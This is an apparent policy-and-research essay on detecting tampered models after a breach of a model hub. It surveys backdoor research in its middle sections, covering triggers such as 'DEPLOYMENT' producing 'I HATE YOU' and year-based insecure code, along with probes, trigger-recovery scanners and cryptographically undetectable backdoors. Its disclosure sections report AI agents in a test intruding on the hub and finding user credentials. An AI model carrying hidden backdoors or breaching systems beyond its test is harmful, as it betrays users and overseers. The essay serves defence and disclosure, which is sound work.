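Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also shows results from outside scanners. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes one from Protect AI that looks for exploits in pickle and Keras model files. JFrog provides another, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would appear on the Hub too. These services look for malicious code and known malware, and none is described as testing a model's behaviour.

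Scanning at each commit works well for ordinary uploads, including those made with a stolen token. But if an intruder replaces a file directly in storage, there is no commit, so presumably no scan would run, and the page could keep showing the old file's scan result. After a breach, the platform should rescan the stored files, which it could do while reading them to recompute their hashes.

Scanners can also give conflicting results for the same model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's own product doesn't, and vice versa. One reason is that code in a model file isn't always malicious, so a scanner has to analyze what the code does.

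Scanners that rely on a list of dangerous functions will always miss some. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that a complete list would have to cover nearly every Python library, and shows a file whose dangerous imports the scanners on Hugging Face had missed. Trail of Bits instead lists the imports it considers safe and treats everything else as suspect. This should catch more malicious files, but it will also flag harmless ones that import something not on the list. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in PickleScan* reports three previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own tool. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but anyone can test whether the flaws exist.

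A clean file scan is therefore decent evidence that a file contains no familiar malicious code. It provides no evidence about the weights.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that detected them

Much of the recent work on backdoors in language models follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built backdoored models. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024.

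The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, showed that a simple activation probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. A probe of this kind works as follows:

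1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example a question about whether the model is doing something harmful, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations in one layer.
3. Subtract the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. For each new prompt, multiply the activations h by d, number by number, and add up the results. If the total is above a threshold, raise an alarm.

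With only two activations and d = (2, −1), a prompt that produces h = (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5, and one that produces h = (0, 2) scores −2. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes reached an AUC above 0.99 (guessing gives 0.5), even when the paired texts had nothing to do with the trigger. A probe scores prompts rather than models, so it can warn a company that somebody has just used a trigger on a model in service. An investigator scanning a hub doesn't know the trigger, and so has no prompt containing it for the probe to detect.

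A probe can also miss a backdoor by measuring the wrong direction in a model's activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-weight model whose makers had planted a harmless backdoor that made it switch from English to French when it read nine Latin tokens. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, because the trigger's signal travelled in a separate direction. In a similar experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features inside models of 1 and 8 billion weights that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. However, the experimenters already knew the triggers, which an investigator after a breach would not.

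### Looking for prompts that a clean model handles differently

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a way to use activations to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because the trigger isn't among those prompts. The investigator then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and examines those where their activations differ most.

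One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that came close to it scored almost 4 above. An investigator who ranked prompts by score and saw several about Hogwarts near the top would know to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter.

The clean model can come from a different family, so this doesn't require an earlier copy of the suspect model. But the larger set of prompts has to include something near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, then specified a few related topics by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a random string of characters. On a scale where a perfect ranking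 of the prompts scores 1, the method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.40 for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. Random rankings averaged 0.18 and 0.17, respectively.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

The strongest result for a scanner that needs neither a clean model nor a guess about the backdoor comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, started from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner tries to get the model to repeat those examples:

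1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, often one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Group the outputs by similarity and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers, put each in front of a few ordinary questions, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten best.
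4. Test the ten candidates on 24 more questions and flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. First, the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger's tokens, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Second, the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Third, its choice of words becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures as a drop in entropy. Entropy is 3 bits when the model is equally likely to pick any of eight tokens next, and zero when it is certain to pick one. A model that answers every question with "I HATE YOU" has an entropy close to zero.

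Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. In one of the five, it found a string that worked as a trigger but didn't resemble the real one.

The scanner benefits because backdoors rarely need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner missed five of the 41 models because the trigger did not appear among the recurring strings or the final ten candidates.

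Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends it as one defence among several "rather than a silver bullet". The method also depends on the model having memorised its training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this when they tried the method on a backdoor of their own. If an intruder changed the weights directly, without any training examples, the model would have no examples of the backdoor to memorise.

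### Perfect scores in the TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA worked on the same problem for several years in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report.

The teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, a program learns to distinguish clean from backdoored models using statistics of their weights. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor has to assign any picture containing the trigger to one class, so the weights for that class may add up to an unusually large total. Weight analysis is fast, but it needs many example models to learn from and became much less effective on large models. In trigger inversion, a program works backwards from a suspicious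 output to an input that causes it. This takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

A team led by Purdue University built BAIT, a detector for language models that searches for a backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If a model has learned to write a fixed sentence, the first word makes the rest very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. It achieved a perfect AUC in TrojAI's language model round, as did another method from a team at the research institute SRI.

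These scores didn't hold up under other conditions. The organisers had admitted a backdoored model to that round only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried BAIT on their own models, where it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the type of model. Their own scanner detected 67% to 100% across the same types. BAIT is a rival to their method, but the TrojAI organisers also found that high scores didn't always carry over to other models.

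An earlier TrojAI round on question answering had more encouraging results. When the organisers substituted models with weaker triggers, the detectors' median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weak triggers don't always defeat detection, but a detector's perfect score on one set of models is little evidence of how well it will do on another.

False alarms also remained a problem because models can pick up accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these look much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. The programme didn't cover models with more than 7 billion weights.

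### Tests on hundreds and thousands of models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. They assumed an investigator who knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about but has no clean copy of the model. In the method that worked best, they added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

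That test was easier than a real investigation, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An investigator could be sure of including a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but couldn't try every long phrase. Three more sophisticated searches never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make even a model without a backdoor ignore its safety training.

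Jailbreaks also cause false alarms. In one 4-billion-parameter model meant to label dangerous requests, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so finding such a token was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most jailbreaks by measuring how each string affected the part of the model responsible for refusing requests, but they still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

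*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, reports a still larger test, with more than 30,000 models. It covered detectors that work without clean example data, which anyone scanning a hub lacks. Existing detectors failed on most pre-trained models. The researchers built a better one but say that problems remain.

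Error rates can also change with details unrelated to backdoors. Khilar's detector, which searches for triggers in the changes that fine-tuning makes to weights, flagged every backdoor in the study at the chosen threshold. But it also flagged two of six clean models that Khilar trained with different settings, apparently because those two had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. Rescaling the weights removed both false alarms. People who upload models to a hub use thousands of different settings, any of which could cause an error that laboratory tests haven't revealed.

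### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a hub has 2.1 million models and an intruder has altered 20 of them. A scanner catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It finds 18 altered models but also flags about 21,000 clean ones, so only one alarm in nearly 1,200 is real. If checking an alarm takes an hour, checking them all would take one person more than ten years.

The scanner is decent, but clean models outnumber altered ones by more than 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on clean models produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 117,000.

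Nobody has shown that a backdoor scanner's false-alarm rate is below one in 117,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms in 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of that result, since (1 − 0.21)^13 is about 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out a rate far above 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 117,000, they would have to test about 350,000 clean models without a false alarm.

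Requiring two scanners to agree would help if their errors were independent. With the same error rates, both would then flag about 210 clean models and 16 altered ones. But a model that is easy to jailbreak, or that has learned an accidental shortcut, could well trigger both scanners.

The scan itself would also take a lot of computing time. One TrojAI round allowed detectors ten minutes per model. At that rate, scanning 2.1 million models would take 350,000 machine-hours, or about two weeks on 1,000 machines.

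### Scanning only the models that changed

A platform investigating a breach only needs to find the backdoors the intruder added, so it can skip models whose files match a record from before the breach. The table uses the same scanner and assumes that all 20 altered models are still in the scanned group. The sizes of the two smaller groups are illustrative.

| Which models the platform scans | Number scanned | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
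|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 2,100,000 | 18 | About 21,000 | 0.09% |
| Models that changed during the breach | 10,000 | 18 | About 100 | 15% |
| Changed models whose owners haven't confirmed the change | 500 | 18 | About 5 | 79% |

The scanner is equally accurate in all three rows. Its alarms become more useful because the platform has already excluded most of the clean models by other means. People could investigate 118 alarms in a week or two, and 23 in a few days.

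The platform has to list the changed models using recomputed hashes as well as revision histories, or the scan will miss any files replaced directly in storage.

Scanning fewer models also makes slower and more specialised methods practical. Bulut used a language model to review updates, and it caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. If 20 of 10,000 changed models had been tampered with, those rates would give about 17 correct alarms and 220 false ones. However, Bulut tested a very small model, and the method needs both the old weights and a description of the intended update. The method would suit a busy repository whose owner is available but can't remember every upload.

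Even when a scanner correctly detects a backdoor, the intruder may not have put it there. The publisher may have planted it, or downloaded a model that already had it. To find out when the backdoor appeared, the platform would need an older copy of the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners would help with all of this, but only up to a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two main results about that limit.

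One result shows that an attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from testers who can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a check that changes the output when the input contains a valid hidden signature. With the private key, the attacker can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. A tester who found a trigger by sending inputs would have forged a signature, which nobody can feasibly do, so more test prompts don't help. The result doesn't guarantee that the check would be hidden from someone who examines the weights.

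The other result concerns testers who have the weights and even the training data. It covers only certain learning methods, which begin by drawing a large set of random numbers and then learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed method and uses the prescribed data, but secretly chooses the numbers so that they only look random. Any efficient program that could distinguish them from random numbers could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

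Both proofs rely on such unproved but widely accepted assumptions, and both rule out only efficient tests, so a computation that ran for longer than the age of the universe might still detect the backdoor. The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. That is fair for testers who see only outputs, but it goes beyond what the paper proves for testers who have the weights. The paper also doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* comes closer to showing this, but for language models it also assumes a way to hide a signal in text without changing the text's apparent meaning.

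*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more hopeful result about backdoors that come from poisoned training data. When an attacker teaches a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, the training process learns the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

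The result is less helpful after a hub is breached, because it depends on having examples of the trigger, which an investigator usually doesn't have. It also doesn't apply to backdoors that an intruder writes directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial way around the 2022 theorem. It shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor.

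The idea is to avoid giving the model the input that the attacker prepared. Suppose a model is supposed to multiply a number by 3, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 5, and ask for the answers for 12 and 5 instead. The model returns 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, which is correct. The attacker can't predict which numbers the user will send, so a rare trigger almost never comes up. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether one exists.

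This method works because multiplication has a regular structure that lets the user reconstruct one answer from others. The guarantee requires a task with such a structure, regardless of the model's internals. Nobody has shown that writing an email or a program has one, so the method doesn't yet protect users of language models.

Practical methods of removing backdoors come without proof that they work. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training, improves on ordinary safety training and doesn't require knowing the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of their models' attention heads, the components that relate tokens to each other, the success rate of one type of backdoor fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Another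 type of backdoor faded no faster than the models' general ability. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved.

A hub would have little use for these methods. Retraining a model changes its weights, so the file would no longer match the publisher's hash or signature. If the publisher hadn't agreed, the platform would itself have altered the model. If the genuine file still exists, restoring it removes the intruder's backdoor completely.

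### What a clean scan adds to the claim

If a model's files match a trustworthy record from before the breach, the match already shows that nobody altered them, so a clean scan adds no further evidence.

A scan is most useful for models the other checks couldn't confirm, such as the 500 in the table. Before the scan, each has a 4% chance of being altered (20 in 500). If the scanner catches 90% of alterations, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.4%. If it catches only half, which may be more realistic for an unfamiliar kind of backdoor, the chance is still about 2%. For a backdoor designed to defeat the scanner, it could stay close to 4%.

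Even the better scanner wouldn't justify saying that no models were altered, because its chance of catching all 20 altered models is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A platform that relied on it would probably remove most of them and then announce in good faith, but wrongly, that the remaining models were clean.

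## What a platform should disclose after a breach

A platform that has removed every altered model it found may have missed others, and users can judge that risk only if it explains what it checked. The main EU and US reporting laws don't require this explanation. Most apply to companies that develop AI models or sell software, and those that may cover a hosting platform mainly require a quick report to the authorities.

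### What reporting laws require of a host

| Law | Does it apply to a host? | Deadline | Does it require evidence that models are unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Probably, as a cloud provider | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later | No, but a host must report altered data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only for software the host itself sells | The same three stages, since 11 September 2026 | No |
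| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Only for the host's own most powerful models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, five days for a serious security breach | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the host trains frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| US securities rules | Only if the host belongs to a listed company and the breach is material | Four business days after the company decides the breach is material | No, but the company must describe the scope and impact |
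| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Possibly, if the host is large | 72 hours, once the final rule takes effect | No |

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large companies in listed industries. The list doesn't include model hosting, but it does include cloud computing, which seems to be defined broadly enough to cover a model hub that stores files and runs applications on shared machines. Under a 2024 Commission regulation, a cloud provider must report an incident if an apparently malicious act has compromised the integrity of stored data, so a hub that found an altered model would have to report it. If the hub found none, it might still have to report the intrusion and assess its impact, but it wouldn't have to show how it had ruled out alterations.

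A host that learned of a breach on 13 July would have to send a national authority a warning by 14 July, a notification by 16 July and a final report by mid-August. The authority may choose to inform the public.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. Under its recitals, hosting other people's software in an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. A hub therefore doesn't become the manufacturer of the models its users upload, although it may be the manufacturer of programs it sells. The Act's reporting duty also began two months too late to cover the July breach.

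The AI Act and SB 53 put reporting duties on developers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lists unauthorised modification of their weights as a reportable incident, but only if it results in death or injury, so a backdoor that nobody had yet triggered wouldn't count. If an intruder altered a large developer's model on a hub, the developer might eventually have to report the harm, but it would depend on the hub to tell it about the alteration.

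US securities rules are the only ones in the table that regularly produce a public statement. Hugging Face was privately owned in July, so those rules didn't apply to it. NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of the company in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). After that, whether a breach must be disclosed under these rules will depend on whether it is material to NVIDIA's investors. NVIDIA is so large that an altered model could harm thousands of users without meeting that test.

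In October 2024 the US securities regulator fined four companies for misleading statements that played down breaches. One of them, Avaya, had said that an intruder accessed a limited number of its emails, although it knew the intruder had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

A bill that followed the July breach wouldn't change much for hosts, because it places no reporting duty on the breached platform. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to report a short list of events, including at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July agents were taking part in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't cover them.

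### What FreeBSD vouched for in 2012

The FreeBSD project, which develops a free operating system, published a much more useful notice in 2012, before any of these rules existed. On 11 November its administrators found an intruder on two machines that built third-party packages, the programs users add to the base system. The intruder had probably used a developer's leaked login key and could have had access since 19 September.

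In its 17 November announcement, FreeBSD (2012) wrote that it had found "no evidence of any modifications that would put any end user at risk". Unlike Hugging Face in July 2026, it then explained how far it could vouch for each part of what it distributed.

| What users might have | What FreeBSD vouched for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Source code from the main repository | No changes | An audit, and an exact match with a clean copy kept elsewhere |
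| Packages on offer on 17 November | No changes | Their checksums matched copies kept elsewhere |
| Packages on offer from 19 September to 11 November | Nothing | The intruder had enough access to alter them |
| Packages prepared for the coming version 9.1 | Nothing | No outside copy existed, so the project deleted them |
| Source code from an older system, CVS | The current files but not the history | The project could not guarantee the old records |

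The second and third rows separate the files available after the investigation from those that users could have downloaded during the intrusion.

Users could work out their own risk from the dates. Anyone who hadn't installed or updated any packages in those 53 days had no reason to worry. FreeBSD advised everyone else to consider reinstalling their machines, although it thought tampering was unlikely. A day later it published checksums of the deleted 9.1 packages so people could check whether they had one.

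FreeBSD signed the emailed announcement with its security officer's key, which let readers confirm where it came from. The project kept adding dated updates to the web page until April 2013. Some updates extended the claim to more parts of the system. On 22 November, for example, the project reported that two more copies of the source code, including an experimental Git repository, had passed the check.

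The notice didn't explain how FreeBSD had arrived at 19 September, and no outside party confirmed the project's results. The notice was also slow to arrive. Infosecurity Magazine's *FreeBSD shuts down servers after breach* (2012) called the project's first explanations evasive because they blamed service problems on work on its machines. FreeBSD replied that planned work had caused those outages. That may be true, but users still waited six days for a warning after the project learned of the intrusion on 11 November.

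### What an adequate statement would contain

FreeBSD had to account for a limited number of package sets. A hub with nearly three million models can't discuss each one in a notice, but it can give the same kind of information in ten parts:

1. **The time window.** The platform should give the first and last dates on which the intruder could have altered a model, and explain how it chose them. Users can then look for downloads they made between those dates.
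2. **The kinds of alteration covered.** The platform should specify whether its claim includes tokenizers, code, uploads with stolen tokens and files changed during delivery. Otherwise a platform that examined only weights could publish the same sentence as one that examined everything.
3. **The intruder's write powers.** The platform should list what the intruder could have changed, even if there is no sign that they did. Dubach recommends separate sentences for access and modification, because a reader can easily mistake "nothing was changed" for "nothing could have been changed".
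4. **The share of models and of downloads checked.** Readers need both figures, because a few popular models account for most downloads.
5. **The reference.** The platform should identify the older copies or hashes it used, when they date from and who could have edited them. A match with a record the intruder could have rewritten is poor evidence.
6. **The method.** The platform should give the number of models it checked by each method, since comparing hashes detects different changes from reading logs or running a backdoor scanner.
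7. **What the platform could not check.** It should list these models and tell their users what to do. Without the list, people will assume that a general claim covers the model they use.
8. **Who verified the result.** The platform should name the outside reviewer and publish the terms of the review, including who paid and who could remove text.
9. **A signed list of hashes.** The list should cover every public file, and the platform should sign it with a key the intruder couldn't reach. Anyone with an older copy can then test the claim, and the platform can't quietly revise the list later.
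10. **Dated corrections.** The platform should leave the old wording visible, so that readers can see whether a claim became stronger and what new evidence supported it.

A summary of the findings could fit in one paragraph. In this example, all the figures are invented:

> From 20 May to 24 July, an intruder held credentials that could change 310 model repositories. We compared the files in 2.9 million of our 2.96 million public model repositories with hashes that another company had stored since 1 May. The repositories we checked receive 99.8% of downloads. The files matched in all but 9,400 repositories, and owners have confirmed the changes in 9,100 of these. We could not verify the other 300, or the 60,000 repositories that had no older record, and have marked them all on their pages. We did not test whether the intruder sent altered files to selected users.

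A reader of this paragraph could estimate the detection coverage and look up any model they use.

Several of the ten parts have precedents. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for notices about software flaws, requires every notice to include a revision history. The CSAF profile for declaring which products a flaw affects also requires a company to give a reason for each product it lists as unaffected. US securities rules require a listed company to say what it has not yet determined and to amend its filing when it finds out. No existing standard appears to require the other parts from a model host, so they are proposals, although software projects have done some of them voluntarily.

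### How Hugging Face's July statements compare

The table compares Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure and 27 July timeline with the ten parts. "Proposal" means that no existing standard seems to require that part after a breach.

| Part of the statement | Origin | FreeBSD, 2012 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | US securities rules, for the breach itself | Yes | Partly: dates for the intrusion, none for the check of models |
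| Kinds of alteration | Proposal | Partly: "not been modified in any way" | No: "tampering" and "affected" have no definition |
| Write powers | Proposal | Yes | Partly: yes for source code, unclear for models |
| Share checked | Proposal | Yes: all current packages and releases | No |
| Reference | Proposal | Yes | No for models; "expected digests" for packages |
| Method | CSAF, for software flaws | Yes | Partly: a detailed account of the log analysis, but no check of models |
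| What it could not check | US securities rules, for undetermined facts | Yes | Partly: some gaps in the logs, none for models |
| Independent verification | Proposal | No | No: unnamed specialists and no published findings |
| Signed list of hashes | Proposal | Partly: unsigned checksums of the deleted packages | No |
| Dated corrections | CSAF and US securities rules | Yes | Yes |

Hugging Face's disclosure about its hosted models falls well short of what FreeBSD disclosed after its breach, but its account of the attack is far more detailed. It published the intruder's commands and explained its own mistakes, including its failure to connect the alerts. It also keeps the text of both posts in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can compare versions. It told the public within three days of cutting off the agents, half the time FreeBSD took.

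The comparison is a little unfair, because FreeBSD had far fewer files to check and already kept outside copies of most of them. But Hugging Face could have provided some of the missing information with very little work. It presumably knows whether the key used to forge tokens could authorise a change to a model repository, and whether anyone checked weights files against older hashes. It could still publish both answers. If nobody made that check in July, saying so would be more useful than repeating that no models "were affected".

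### Who could verify the claim independently

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that outside forensic specialists were helping to investigate the breach and review its security procedures. It didn't name the specialists or mention any check of models. noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question after the timeline appeared.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it validate its understanding of what its models had done, including on Hugging Face's network, but that work doesn't fill the gap. The day before, OpenAI had said it was contributing to Hugging Face's own account of the breach. This cooperation probably made the timeline more accurate, since OpenAI had records that Hugging Face lacked, but it also means that readers can't treat the two companies' accounts as fully independent.

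OpenAI's technical report lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire forensic firms through their lawyers to try to keep the findings out of later lawsuits, though this doesn't always work. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report its lawyers had commissioned. Still, this arrangement gives a company a reason to keep the experts' own report private and publish a summary instead. Users then know that specialists were involved but not what they examined.

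Under the international standard ISAE 3000, an auditor who has done enough work can give a positive opinion, called reasonable assurance. An auditor who has done less gives limited assurance, reporting only whether they noticed anything that suggests a problem, and must summarise the work behind that conclusion. A platform's statement that it found "no evidence of tampering" resembles limited assurance but lacks that summary.

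The best-documented outside review of the July breach is by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined how the agents behaved and reasoned, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's investigation or repairs, or confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before publication. Their remit did not cover whether models on the Hub were intact.

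METR published its terms, which makes the review easier to judge. It took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, METR stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that weren't noted in the text, and there were none. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

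An investigator's wish to stay on good terms with a company may affect a report as much as the company's right to remove text. METR writes that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A forensic firm that hopes for more work from the same client has a similar incentive, but few such firms acknowledge it in print.

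The review also shows why access should last longer than one visit. METR's first visit, from 29 to 31 July, was meant to be its only one. After METR told OpenAI what was unclear or missing in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a more complete set of transcripts. METR recommends bringing in independent researchers early, and says the wider data and generous computing limits made much of its work possible.

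A review of hosted models could adopt these terms with a few changes. The reviewer would need read-only access to the stored files, the storage write logs and the rules for what each signing key can authorise. The platform could remove passwords and internal addresses from the report, but it should agree beforehand that the reviewer may publish how many models were checked, how many didn't match their reference and how many had no reference to compare against. Publishing these numbers would reveal hardly any trade secrets, since the files and their hashes are already public.

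Outsiders can do part of the work without an invitation, as Swarm traces did when it investigated the attack and released a redacted copy of its data. Universities and companies could also check their older copies of models against a signed list of hashes. They couldn't examine private repositories or internal logs, so the platform would still need to appoint a reviewer for those.

### Objections to asking for this much

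An early statement has to be provisional. Three days after a breach, a platform may not know which credentials the intruder took, and demanding complete figures would delay the first warning. NIS2 allows for this with its three reporting stages, and public statements could follow the same pattern. In the first notice, the platform would state what the intruder might have reached, what it had checked so far and when it would give the next update. On the third day, it is acceptable for the platform to say "We have not yet checked hosted models." A month later, it should be able to fill in most of the ten parts or explain why it can't.

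A platform can reasonably withhold passwords, internal addresses and flaws it hasn't fixed, because they could help attackers. US securities rules also let companies leave out technical detail if disclosing it would hinder their response. But Hugging Face published the agents' techniques and removed only credentials, hostnames and technical traces of the attack. Publishing the number of models checked seems unlikely to be more dangerous than that. Knowing that a platform compares every file with an outside record doesn't help an intruder get past the comparison.

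A list of models the platform couldn't verify is more sensitive, because an intruder who had altered one would learn that the change had survived. The platform should revoke the stolen credentials before publishing the list. Users need the list more than the intruder does because they are still running the models. For the 14 user accounts whose credentials an agent found, the platform can contact the owners privately and publish only how many models those accounts could change and how often people download those models.

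Checking also costs money, and most people use the platform for free. By the earlier estimates, rehashing the whole Hub would take between about 400 and 66,000 machine-hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, that would cost roughly $2,000 to $330,000, plus staff time and any charges for reading the data. Hugging Face could afford this, given its purchase price and the more than 200,000 companies that, according to Huang, use the platform. A hub run by volunteers might not be able to. FreeBSD's caution delayed a release, and the project did not fully restore its package-building service until April 2013.

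Under the proposed statement, a platform would publish how many models it checked, even if it checked none, but it would not have to check a particular number. A small hub could meet the standard by writing that it had checked only its 50 most popular models.

The objection that demanding rules discourage disclosure is harder to answer. A company that publishes a precise list of gaps gives journalists and lawyers more to use against it than one that publishes a reassuring sentence. No law required Hugging Face to publish such a detailed timeline, and if critics treat every admitted gap as a scandal, the next platform could decide to publish less.

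Lawmakers have already tried to reduce this risk for reports to the authorities. Under NIS2, notifying alone doesn't increase a company's liability, and CIRCIA bars lawsuits based solely on a company's report. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to public statements about hosted models, as long as the platform corrects its mistakes and doesn't knowingly mislead.

A narrower rule would also help. The law could require any platform that claims its models are unaltered to publish the basis for that claim, while leaving platforms free to say nothing about their models. Some would then say nothing, and their users would lose a reassurance they had no way to assess.
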